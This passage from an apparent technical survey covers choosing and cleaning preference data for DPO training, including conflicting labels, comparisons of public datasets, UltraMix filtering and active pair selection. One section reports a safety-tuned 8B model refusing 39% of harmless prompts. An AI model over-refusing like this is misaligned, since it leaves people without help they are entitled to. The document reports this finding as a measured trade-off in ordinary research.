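Domains can conflict even when every label is right. A different problem arises when one pair gets conflicting labels, for example because the more helpful response is less honest. Reversing a label reverses the gradient direction, so no change in proportions can satisfy both criteria. If a share s of a pair's labels favors response A, the loss is lowest when the model's implicit preference for A, σ(m), equals s, where m is the margin. If three of four criteria favor A, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. If the criteria split evenly, it is lowest at 0, so training on the pair only pulls the model back to where it started.

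Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found explicit conflicts of this kind in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. They propose discarding them with a score called preference divergence. For a pair whose label comes from criterion k, it is

$$\mathrm{PD}=-\sum_{k'\neq k}\Delta r_{k'}$$

where Δr is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under another criterion. Suppose the label is for instruction following, and the normalized gaps for truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The divergence is −1.9, and the pair is a good candidate to keep. If the first two gaps were −0.8 and −0.6, the divergence would be +0.9, because the other criteria mostly contradict the label.

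To get the gaps, they train a small reward model for each criterion, with a penalty that stops it from favoring long answers. They scale each model's gaps to between −1 and 1, add them up, keep the pairs with the most negative divergence, and run standard DPO on those. Each pair needs a label for only one criterion.

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and kept 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 50% of the HelpSteer pairs. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

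| Training data | UltraFeedback (%) | HelpSteer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 14.00 | 8.25 |
| All pairs, one criterion each | 21.14 | 9.97 |
| All pairs, labels from the average rating | 22.21 | 9.55 |
| Random subset | 19.56 | 8.50 |
| Lowest divergence, from reward models | 26.11 | 12.13 |
| Lowest divergence, from existing ratings | 25.38 | 12.41 |

The model trained on the selected UltraFeedback pairs scored 6.6 points higher than the one trained on the random subset, a gap of about three standard errors on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. When conflicts in the dataset were raised from 10% to 30%, the score from training on all pairs fell from 21.14% to 16.44%, while the score from training on the selected subset fell only from 26.11% to 24.71%. Training on the pairs with the highest divergence left the model worse than it was before DPO.

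The paper attributes the gain to removing conflicts, but the method also favors pairs with large score gaps, because the divergence is most negative when the chosen response wins by a wide margin on every other criterion. A comparison with pairs whose criteria agree but whose score gaps are ordinary would separate the two effects. The last row is the practical result for a team that already has ratings for each criterion, since computing the divergence from those ratings takes no extra training and works about as well.

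Other results disagree about whether to discard conflicting pairs at all. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varied their share in DPO-based training on two objectives and found that they hurt the achievable trade-offs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, using a method that chooses which pair to label under which criterion. It tested the method on three models and three datasets with a budget of 1,800 labels. Excluding conflicting pairs and spending the same budget on others lowered the average reward in all nine settings, most of all on PKU-SafeRLHF. Without this restriction, the method picked conflicting pairs 29% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset.

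The proposed explanation is that a model can't agree with both criteria when they conflict on a pair, so at least one label always produces an update. That update may not improve the model. The same kind of reward models supplied both the labels and the scores, and the effect was small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

Both findings can hold because the training and the goals differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran plain DPO and measured one overall win rate, for which a label that most criteria reject is close to an error. Vu and colleagues balanced the gradients of separate criteria and measured the average reward across them. A team that runs plain DPO for a general chat model should probably drop or relabel pairs with such labels. I would be more careful with safety data, because a model learns when to refuse from the requests on which helpfulness and harmlessness disagree.

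A team can check whether two objectives conflict before training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) counted how often two reward models, one for each objective, ranked a pair of the SFT model's own responses the same way. Agreement near 50% means the objectives are unrelated. If agreement is well below 50%, improving one objective will usually worsen the other, as happened with the dialogue objectives tested in the paper.

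### Combining safety datasets

Merging several datasets for one domain brings redundancy as well as conflict. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selected 30,000 of the 259,000 pairs in five safety datasets, or 11.6%, without using a judge or a trial DPO run.

One method represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. It uses the main directions along which these differences vary in the largest dataset as a shared "anchor". For each of the other datasets, it keeps the directions that the anchor doesn't cover. A greedy search then adds pairs one at a time, favoring large differences in directions that the pairs already selected don't cover.

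On Llama 3.2 3B, they measured robustness as the average share of attacks that fail across four sets of harmful or adversarial prompts.

| Training data | Robustness (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.6 | 52.5 |
| 30,000 random pairs | 81.1 | 54.1 |
| 30,000 pairs from clustering | 89.8 | 57.0 |
| 30,000 pairs from DOG-DPO | 96.6 | 57.6 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 97.7 | 60.3 |

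On Gemma 3 1B, the selected subset beat the full data on both measures, though clustering had slightly higher utility. Ranking pairs only by the size of their difference did much worse, so coverage mattered. Ranking this way raised the success rate of one family of attacks on the 3B model from 2.9% to 21.4%. Selecting the pairs took under 24 minutes.

This result is limited evidence about mixtures because the utility score averages only TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests for toxic language. Neither would reveal a loss in mathematics, code or instruction following. Over-refusal is another risk. In the same comparison, a competing selection method cut attack success to almost zero on an 8B model, but the model then refused 39% of harmless prompts.

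### Adding one domain at a time

A team can set its mixture by starting with a general base and adding pairs for each domain. Each domain needs a target score that the new pairs should raise and at least one guard score that they shouldn't lower.

| Domain | Target score | Guard score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MATH |
| Mathematics | MATH | AlpacaEval, IFEval |
| Code | HumanEval+ (programming problems with tests) | AlpacaEval, IFEval |
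| Instruction following | IFEval, IFBench | AlpacaEval, GSM8K |
| Safety | Attack success on HarmBench | Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest |

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) compares training on mixed data with merging separately trained models, and also scores harmlessness with both a safety benchmark and a refusal benchmark.

1. Train on the base mixture with three seeds and record every score. A published mixture can serve as the base, such as UltraMix, which Djuhera and colleagues filtered from public datasets. The differences between seeds show how much of a later change is noise.
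2. Before adding a domain, run DPO briefly on its pairs alone and compute the margins on held-out pairs from the other domains. If most of those margins turn negative, expect interference and start with a small share.
3. Add the domain at two sizes, for example 5% and 15% of the total, and remove base pairs at random to make room. Keeping the total fixed keeps the number of updates fixed too, so the comparison tests the content of the pairs.
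4. Keep the domain if its target score rises by at least two standard errors and no guard score falls by more than a limit that the team set in advance. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so the standard error of one score near 80% is about 1.7 points, and a one-point gain like that of the program-checked pairs isn't enough.
5. Use the new mixture as the base for the next domain.
6. At the end, remove each domain in turn and retrain, because a domain that helped early may have become redundant.

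Testing five domains at two sizes makes ten comparisons. Even if none of the additions had any effect, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one passed the two-standard-error test, so the team should repeat the winning runs with new seeds. An 8B Tülu 3 DPO run took 10 hours on eight GPUs, so ten comparisons and a baseline with three seeds each would take about 2,640 GPU-hours. Screening with one seed and repeating only the promising additions would cut the total by more than half.

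## Comparing and cleaning public preference datasets

A team can also build its dataset from public preference sets. The main ones differ in size by a factor of about 25 and in who or what labelled them, but they share many prompts.

| Dataset | Size | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless (HH-RLHF) | 170,000 pairs | Conversations between people and an assistant | Anthropic models | People |
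| UltraFeedback | 64,000 prompts, 256,000 responses | UltraChat, ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct, FLAN, FalseQA, TruthfulQA | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Nectar | About 180,000 prompts, seven responses each | LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Evol-Instruct, FLAN | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2, Mistral and others | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Mostly ShareGPT | Mostly Nvidia models | People, on five attributes |
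| HelpSteer3 | Over 40,000 pairs | General, science, code and multilingual requests | Various open models | People |
| Tülu 3 mix (8B) | About 272,000 pairs | SFT prompts, UltraFeedback, WildChat, personas | Pool of open and proprietary models | Mostly GPT-4o |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 pairs | Several earlier public sets | Many models | Taken from the earlier sets |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Evol-Instruct and other coding problems | Working code, and a copy with bugs inserted | By construction |
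| UltraMix | 190,000 pairs | Five of the sets above | As in those sets | Original labels that a reward model confirmed |

ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. In Evol-Instruct, a language model rewrites instructions to make them harder. FLAN turns academic language tasks into instructions.

UltraMix, the newest of these datasets, contains only pairs from the older ones (Djuhera et al., ICLR 2026). Nectar also reuses prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Merging these datasets therefore adds fewer new prompts than you would expect from their sizes. Nectar's reported 3.8 million comparisons come from counting all 21 possible pairs among the seven responses to each prompt, and extra pairs on the same prompt add little.

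### Head-to-head comparisons

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, separately on each of 14 public preference sets and averaged the scores over six categories of benchmarks. The sets kept their original sizes, from 6,949 to 500,000 pairs. For a second test, which compared DPO with the reinforcement-learning method PPO, they used five sets. They cut four to 60,908 pairs each, and the fifth had only 20,465.

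| Training data | Source of labels | Pairs | Average | Average after cutting to 60,908 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, mean of separate ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer (first version) | People | 9,270 | 58.0 | – |
| StackExchange | Votes on web answers | 500,000 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.8 | 56.8 |
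| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People | 20,465 | 54.7 | 54.7 |

The five sets ranked in the same order after the cut, so size doesn't explain the ranking. The order was also the same under PPO. The larger sets lost 0.3 to 1.1 points, less than about half a point per halving, which fits the small gains per doubling in other experiments.

The average doesn't show which abilities each set improved or harmed. Factual knowledge scores all stayed within a point of the SFT model's, while the best sets raised truthfulness and instruction following by more than eight points. Chatbot Arena ranks near the bottom because training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. Without safety in the average, the 2023 Arena set rises from thirteenth place to fourth. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

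Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic data with a separate rating for each aspect of quality works best. HelpSteer, in which people rated each aspect separately, did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs. The evidence that the labels should come from a model is weaker. In the closest comparison, the AlpacaFarm set labeled by GPT-4 scored 56.9 and the set labeled by people scored 56.2, but the GPT-4 set was also twice as large.

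Yu and colleagues controlled for size more directly when choosing data for their LIONs experiments. They trained the same Gemma-2b SFT model separately on up to 10,000 pairs from each of twelve sets and kept the six sets with the best MT-Bench scores. These were HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a set of human comparisons of summaries, and three smaller sets (Distilabel-Orca, Distilabel-Capybara and Py-DPO, which covers Python code). MT-Bench is too small to rank sets of similar quality reliably, but it can separate strong sets from harmful ones.

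The screening determined which sets to include but not how much of each to use. In the resulting mixture of 264,000 pairs, HH-RLHF and the summary comparisons make up two thirds, mainly because they are large. The team later added Nectar, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF for its final models because more data had helped in its other experiments.

Djuhera and colleagues compared five preference datasets on two models they had trained on the Tülu 3 SFT data. The score is the average over fourteen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code.

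| Training data | Updates in one epoch | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 mix | 2,132 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mix | 345 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | about 470 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 430 | 50.16 | 58.11 |

The team held the learning rate, β, batch size and number of epochs constant, but the number of pairs varied. The models trained on HelpSteer2 received only 83 updates, so its low score may reflect undertraining more than poor data. The score doesn't contradict the first HelpSteer's good results in the 2024 comparison.

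Training on Code-Preference-Pairs gave both models their best scores on the HumanEval coding test. It also lowered the Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by ten points, but did not lower the Qwen model's. Using a specialist set as the only preference data is therefore risky, and the size of the risk depends on the model.

The Tülu 3 mix also beat the other four sets on all six further models tested, which had different SFT data, though it might have an advantage on models trained on Tülu 3 SFT data. The order of the next two sets is less certain, because the paper's summary table puts UltraFeedback ahead of the ORPO mix on five of those six models, while its detailed tables have the two columns swapped.

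UltraFeedback ranked first of 14 datasets in the first comparison, among the top six of 12 in the second, and second or third of five in the last. The Tülu 3 mix, which reuses many of UltraFeedback's prompts with newer responses, did better than UltraFeedback on every model in the last comparison. All three results favour datasets that cover many kinds of request and include responses from many models. None of the experiments included both Nectar and the Tülu 3 mix, so it is unknown which is better.

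### Errors in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback can give good results even if its labels are noisy. GPT-4 gave each response a written critique, an overall score out of ten, and separate ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Hugging Face used the overall scores to make a widely used set of pairs. For each prompt, it took the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

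In 2023, the data-labelling software company Argilla noticed that some responses with an overall score of 10 had very negative critiques. The selection rule made this error much worse, because a response with a false 10 almost always becomes the chosen one. If 1% of responses had a false 10, then with four responses per prompt, about 4% of prompts would have at least one, and most of those would produce a mislabelled pair.

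Argilla avoided the faulty overall scores by ranking responses by the mean of their four separate ratings. UltraFeedback's developers later corrected the overall scores. Ivison and colleagues compared the two ranking methods and got 61.0 with the mean rating and 60.3 with the overall score. This small difference may have causes other than the scoring error, since the two methods choose different pairs even when every score is right.

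Ties are also a problem, because GPT-4 often gave two responses the same score, and a script that must name a winner then picks one arbitrarily. The mean of four ratings can take more values than a single whole-number score, so it produces fewer ties. Dropping the remaining ties loses no information.

UltraFeedback also includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that many teams use to evaluate their trained models. Argilla's cleaned version removes them. A team that keeps them can't tell whether a higher TruthfulQA score comes from a more truthful model or from training on the test questions.

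The TruthfulQA contamination probably doesn't explain why UltraFeedback ranks so high in the comparison of 14 datasets. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark in the truthfulness category, and without that category UltraFeedback still leads by 1.8 points, with HelpSteer second. HH-RLHF falls slightly below the SFT model.

TruthfulQA scores also change a lot for reasons unrelated to the test questions. Djuhera and colleagues found that training on UltraFeedback raised the Llama model's TruthfulQA score by 3.4 points, from 46.8 to 50.3, while training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised it by 9.3 points. A gain on this benchmark alone is therefore poor evidence that a dataset teaches truthfulness, even if the dataset has been decontaminated.

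### Building UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues made UltraMix by filtering and combining the five sets they had compared. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had supplied the subject and quality labels, also rated each prompt's difficulty. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, scored the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs in the Tülu 3 mix, the ORPO mix, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

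The recipe then has five steps:

1. Keep a pair only if its prompt is rated good or excellent, the prompt is harder than "very easy", and the chosen response has a higher reward than the rejected one.
2. Within each set, drop the quarter of the remaining pairs whose chosen responses have the lowest rewards. For Code-Preference-Pairs, drop the lowest 80%, so that code doesn't dominate.
3. Where a prompt appears more than once, keep the pair whose chosen response has the highest reward. This leaves 170,000 pairs.
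4. Add 17,000 pairs, mainly in mathematics and code, whose chosen response has the higher reward.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high rewards, accepting prompts of average quality.

The final UltraMix dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 mix. Training the Llama model on it took 8 GPU-hours instead of 11. About 81% of its pairs come from the Tülu 3 mix, so UltraMix is mostly a filtered version of that mix.

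| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mix, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Tülu 3 mix, without pairs whose rejected response had the higher reward | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix after step 3 (170,000 pairs) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix after step 4 (187,000 pairs) | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix (190,000 pairs) | 56.04 | 62.05 |
| UltraMix recipe with only the reward filter | 51.74 | 57.77 |
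| UltraMix recipe with only the prompt-quality filter | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix recipe without the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |

The full recipe beat the Tülu 3 mix by 2.1 points on the Llama model and 2.5 on the Qwen model. It also scored higher on the six other models, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. The paper gives one score per model and doesn't report variation between seeds, but an advantage on all eight models is unlikely to be luck.

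The second row is the most useful for a team with little time. Deleting the misordered pairs from the Tülu 3 mix, with no other change, gave about 40% to 50% of UltraMix's gain and did at least as well as the recipe's first three steps combined. The same deletion improved results for all five sets on both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

Djuhera and colleagues conclude from the last three rows that no single filter is enough. That holds for the pool of five sets, but their result for the Tülu 3 mix shows that the reward filter can work alone when the starting mixture is already balanced. When only that filter was applied to the pool, the Llama model's MATH score was 13.8, compared with 22.7 for the unfiltered Tülu 3 mix. A change in the balance of subjects is a likely cause of the lower score.

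The gain in the last step can't be credited to its 3,000 added pairs alone. The paper's breakdown of sources shows that, between the last two versions, the number of Tülu 3 pairs also rose by about 11,700 and the number of UltraFeedback pairs fell by about 8,800. Removing duplicates again after the additions may have replaced one set's version of a prompt with the other's.

The paper also compares its recipe with a rule that keeps only the pairs with the largest reward gaps. In the table for this comparison, the gap rule combined with the quality filter has exactly the same fourteen scores as the 170,000-pair version of UltraMix, on both models. On the Qwen model, the gap rule alone scores within 0.03 points of the unfiltered Tülu 3 mix. Different training data would not produce such matches, so the table probably contains copying errors and can't support a conclusion.

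A separate test on HelpSteer3 is more credible. Deleting misordered pairs raised the average slightly, while keeping only pairs above the 60th percentile of reward gap lowered it. The second filter discards most of the data, so the drop may come from training on fewer pairs with fewer updates.

Part of UltraMix's advantage comes from TruthfulQA, and the paper describes no step that removes benchmark questions from the training data. Without TruthfulQA, the lead over the Tülu 3 mix shrinks from 2.1 to 1.7 points on the Llama model and barely changes on the Qwen model, but the 170,000-pair version's small lead on the Llama model disappears. The higher TruthfulQA scores may not come from training on test questions, since deleting misordered pairs from the Tülu 3 mix raised the Llama model's score from 56.8 to 61.3 without adding any prompts.

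**The experiments lack a random baseline.** Training on 190,000 random pairs from the same five sets would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of pairs rather than from mixing sources or training for fewer steps. Yu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 10,000 pairs, testing five selection rules based on response length, response quality, prompt diversity or score gap. Only one rule did at least as well as random selection on both of their benchmarks. It dropped pairs with a score gap below 2 on a ten-point scale, grouped the rest by score gap, and took the pairs with the best chosen responses from each group.

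The scores used in that rule can also be rough. Many pairs had no ratings, so the team predicted them with a reward model. Where GPT-4's ratings were available, the predictions were off by 1.4 points on average, which can easily move a pair across a two-point threshold.

### When the filter shares the labeller's mistakes

A reward model that disagrees with a label may itself be wrong. As an invented example, suppose 85% of a dataset's labels are right and a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. The table shows the effect of deleting every pair where the label and the reward model disagree, first if their errors are independent, and then if the reward model repeats 60% of the labeller's errors.

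| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs deleted | 29% | 17% |
| Deleted pairs whose label was wrong | 41% | 35% |
| Wrong labels among the pairs kept | 4.2% | 10.8% |

In both cases, most of the deleted pairs had correct labels. The filter is still worthwhile when errors are independent, because it cuts the error rate from 15% to about 4%. When errors are shared, the filter deletes fewer pairs, so the dataset looks cleaner, but most of the wrong labels remain. Whether the cleaner labels make up for the lost pairs also depends on how well DPO tolerates label noise.

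In practice, the labeller and the reward model are likely to share errors. If both favour long answers, the filter keeps the pairs in which a long, worse answer won. FsfairX was also trained on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so it wasn't an independent check on UltraFeedback. Even so, it disagreed with roughly a quarter of UltraFeedback's labels.

Djuhera and colleagues checked their choice of reward model against a second one, Skywork, on the Tülu 3 and ORPO mixes. The distributions of reward gaps looked similar, but this is weak support for their choice because two models can produce the same distribution while flagging different pairs as misordered. Counting how often both models reject the same pairs would be a better test.

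A reward model's benchmark score is also a poor guide to its usefulness. In the PPO experiments of Ivison and colleagues, one 13B reward model scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, and another scored 61.0. The language model trained with the lower-scoring one had a slightly higher average evaluation score, 62.2 against 61.6. Filtering DPO data is a different use of a reward model, but the performance of the resulting language model is what matters there too.

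The final evaluation can share the same bias. If GPT-4 both labels the pairs and judges the chat benchmark, training can raise the win rate by teaching the model GPT-4's preferences. UltraFeedback may have had this advantage in the 14-set comparison, because two of the three instruction-following benchmarks were versions of AlpacaEval. UltraMix's results don't have this problem, since its fourteen benchmarks check answers against a key or with a program. But none of them measures open-ended chat, where a reward model's preferences would do the most harm.

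### A cleaning checklist

The order matters, because each step can undo or distort a later one.

1. Record the exact version of each public set, where its prompts and responses come from, and what labelled them. Several versions of UltraFeedback with the same prompts but different pairs are in circulation.
2. Rebuild the labels from the most detailed ratings available. Then read the 50 chosen responses with the highest scores and the 50 rejected ones with the lowest. A parsing error like UltraFeedback's shows up at the extremes.
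3. Delete ties, pairs with identical responses, and responses that are empty or cut off.
4. Remove prompts that overlap with any benchmark in the evaluation plan. Do this before merging, so that one set's contaminated prompts don't reach the final mixture through another.
5. Merge the sets and remove duplicate prompts. If two sets have different responses to a prompt, prefer the version with stronger or newer response models, since regenerating responses helped in the Tülu 3 experiments.
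6. Score both responses in every pair with a reward model from a different family than the labeller and with different training data. Mark the pairs whose rejected response scores higher.
7. Read 100 of the marked pairs at random before deleting any. If 40 of the labels are wrong, the true share is probably between 30% and 50%. If only a few are wrong, the reward model is the problem, and the team should try another one. Check the marked pairs separately for code and mathematics, where running the program or checking the answer is more reliable than a reward score.
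8. Apply any filter for prompt quality or minimum reward within each source and subject, and keep it mild. UltraMix's first version lost ground to the Tülu 3 mix on IFEval and code after strict filtering.
9. Compare the shares of each subject before and after cleaning, and restore pairs where a useful subject has shrunk.
10. Train on the cleaned set, on the uncleaned set, and on a random subset of the uncleaned set with the same number of pairs as the cleaned one, using the same seeds and number of updates. Include at least one benchmark that doesn't rely on an LLM judge and one chat benchmark whose judge played no part in the labelling.

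## Choosing which pairs to have labelled

A team that pays annotators to compare new responses has to choose the pairs before they are labelled, so it can't use the labels to judge them, as it could when pruning a public dataset that already has labels. *ActiveDPO* (2025) deals with the basic version of this problem, in which a team has n unlabelled pairs and money for k labels, and wants to label the k pairs that will produce the best model after DPO.

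In DPO experiments, labelling the pairs that the model is least sure about has mostly done no better than labelling pairs chosen at random. Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality has worked much better, but a team that can predict the difference well may not need the labels.

### Uncertainty and expected information

Active selection uses the current model, or a reward model, to choose which pairs to label next. If a reward model gives one response a 98% chance of winning, the label will almost certainly confirm the prediction. If it gives 50%, the responses may be equally good, in which case the label is random, or the reward model may not yet have learned what separates them.

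Expected information gain tells the two cases apart. It needs several reward models, or one with several output heads, each giving its own probability p_k that the first response wins:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}H(p_k)$$

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome in bits, which is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0.47 at 90% or 10%. If ten heads all give 50%, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If five give 90% and five give 10%, the average is also 50%, but the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because the label will show which five were closer to the truth.

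Researchers have proposed different rules for choosing pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs of nearly equal responses, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) pair responses as in a Swiss chess tournament, using an approximate information-gain rule, and report a clear advantage over random pairing when labels are few. Both methods aim to learn the preferences themselves from few labels, which is a slightly different goal from producing a good model with DPO.

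Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, address DPO directly. Generating responses is cheap compared with labelling them, so they generate many per prompt and buy labels for only some of the possible pairs. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best one, and the choice of pairs enters both through a single information matrix. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label on a pair whose first response wins with probability p contributes

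$$p(1-p)\,g\,g^{\top}$$

to a matrix of this kind, where g is the gradient of the pair's margin with respect to the weights. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.02 for a 98% favourite, which supports buying near-ties. But g is close to zero when the two responses are almost identical, so the most informative pairs are close in quality and different in content. Han and colleagues report better results per label than common heuristics on movie reviews and on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data. The difficulty in practice is that p depends on the very preferences that the labels are meant to reveal, so a team that buys all its labels in one batch has to start from a guess.

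### Active preference learning

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) collect labels in rounds. In each round, the current model writes two responses to each of several thousand prompts. They label the 128 pairs with the largest absolute difference in implicit reward, then run DPO again from the original weights on all the pairs labelled so far. This selects pairs that the model ranks confidently rather than near-ties. They reason that some of those confident rankings will be wrong, and DPO gives a confidently wrong pair a large gradient weight. An optional first step keeps only prompts for which the model's responses have high entropy.

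Muldrew and colleagues tested this with nine seeds on two models, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that continued movie reviews positively and an 805-million-parameter Pythia that summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. On the reviews, 256 labels gave a win rate over the starting model of 82% for confident pairs and 76% for random ones. With 768 labels, the rates were 90% and 88%. On the summaries, 512 labels gave 60% and 56%. The entropy step did not consistently improve the results, and they recommend leaving it out.

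There was no difference after the first 128 labels, because every implicit reward is zero before training and the ranking therefore can't separate the pairs. A team that sends one batch to annotators and then trains once can't use this method.

Selecting pairs also takes compute. Without the entropy step, the summarization experiment generated 4,096 responses to choose 128 pairs, or 32 responses per labelled pair, while random selection needs two. The entropy step samples eight responses for each of 8,192 prompts, which raises the number to more than 500 per labelled pair.

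### Random Is Hard to Beat

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active preference learning with random selection on newer models. The active method was the two-step version, which selects first by entropy and then by the difference in implicit rewards. They used online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps writing the candidate responses, a judge labels the selected pairs, and training continues from the current weights. The prompts came from 10,000-pair samples of the Anthropic harmlessness data, the Anthropic helpfulness data and UltraFeedback. Each run had one epoch of SFT followed by 625 training steps, with three seeds per setting.

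The models were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges included DeBERTa (a small, weak reward model), Beaver (a safety reward model), Skywork (a strong reward model) and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured the win rate over the SFT model and the change in normalized accuracy, averaged over seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Normalized accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the right option the highest probability after adjusting for the options' length. It checks whether the model lost general ability while training on the judge's preferences.

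Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, judge and model, and the higher accuracy in 11. In the table, a collapse is a combination whose average accuracy fell by more than nine points.

| Judge | Combinations | Random had higher win rate | Random had better accuracy | Collapses, random | Collapses, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
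| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (three sizes) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Oh and colleagues describe the difference in win rate as negligible, but random selection was clearly ahead with the GPT-5 judges. Its lead in those six combinations ranged from 3.4 to 18.7 percentage points and was largest for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness (85.1% against 66.4%, with standard deviations of about one point). For Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, the actively trained model won 49% to 52% of comparisons, no improvement over SFT.

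Active selection did best with Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With the Beaver judge, its win rate was 75.9%, against 54.9% for random selection, and accuracy stayed level, whereas it fell by 9.6 points on average with random selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, but the evidence is thin. In those settings, the averages and standard deviations fit one seed in three losing 25 to 33 points while the other two change far less. That makes about six collapses in 81 random runs and three in 81 active ones, a difference chance could easily produce. Oh and colleagues also say that the benefit shrinks with stronger models, yet Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge showed nearly as large a gap as Gemma-2B.

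The collapses show why the accuracy check matters. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none, and all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, even though the win rate was above 70%.

Their explanation for the main result is that modern models learn most of what they need in pretraining, so preference training mainly adjusts style, and responses sampled from the current model are informative enough without selection. That is plausible, but none of the experiments varied the strength of pretraining while holding the rest fixed. The selection rule may also have contributed to the result. As training goes on, the model ranks more of its confident pairs correctly, and those pairs have small gradient weights, so the model may have learned less per step with active selection.

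They also found that one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time is a strong objection to active selection when a model supplies cheap labels, but a weak one when people label the pairs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the extra 172 seconds cost 14 cents, or about 0.2 cents for each of the 64 prompts in a batch. For a team buying human labels, the lack of benefit is a better reason to avoid active selection.

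The study tested only one selection rule, on models of up to seven billion parameters, and it kept the entropy step that Muldrew and colleagues had advised against. It didn't test rules that select pairs with a large difference in quality.

### Selecting for a large difference in quality

The best earlier result for active selection in DPO comes from such a rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, March 2026) used 30 open models from 12 families to answer the UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model with several heads scored every response and estimated how uncertain each score was. A selection rule then picked one pair per prompt, a large LLM judge labelled it, and the reward model learned from the new labels before the next batch.

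They compared existing rules with two of their own. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible set of scores from the reward model's uncertainty and takes the highest-scoring response, then draws again and takes the lowest-scoring one. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest score difference that the uncertainty allows. For each rule, they trained the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on the resulting dataset and averaged its gains on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and scored it on RewardBench 2.

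| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO gain (points) | Reward-model gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback rule (best of four, random other) | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
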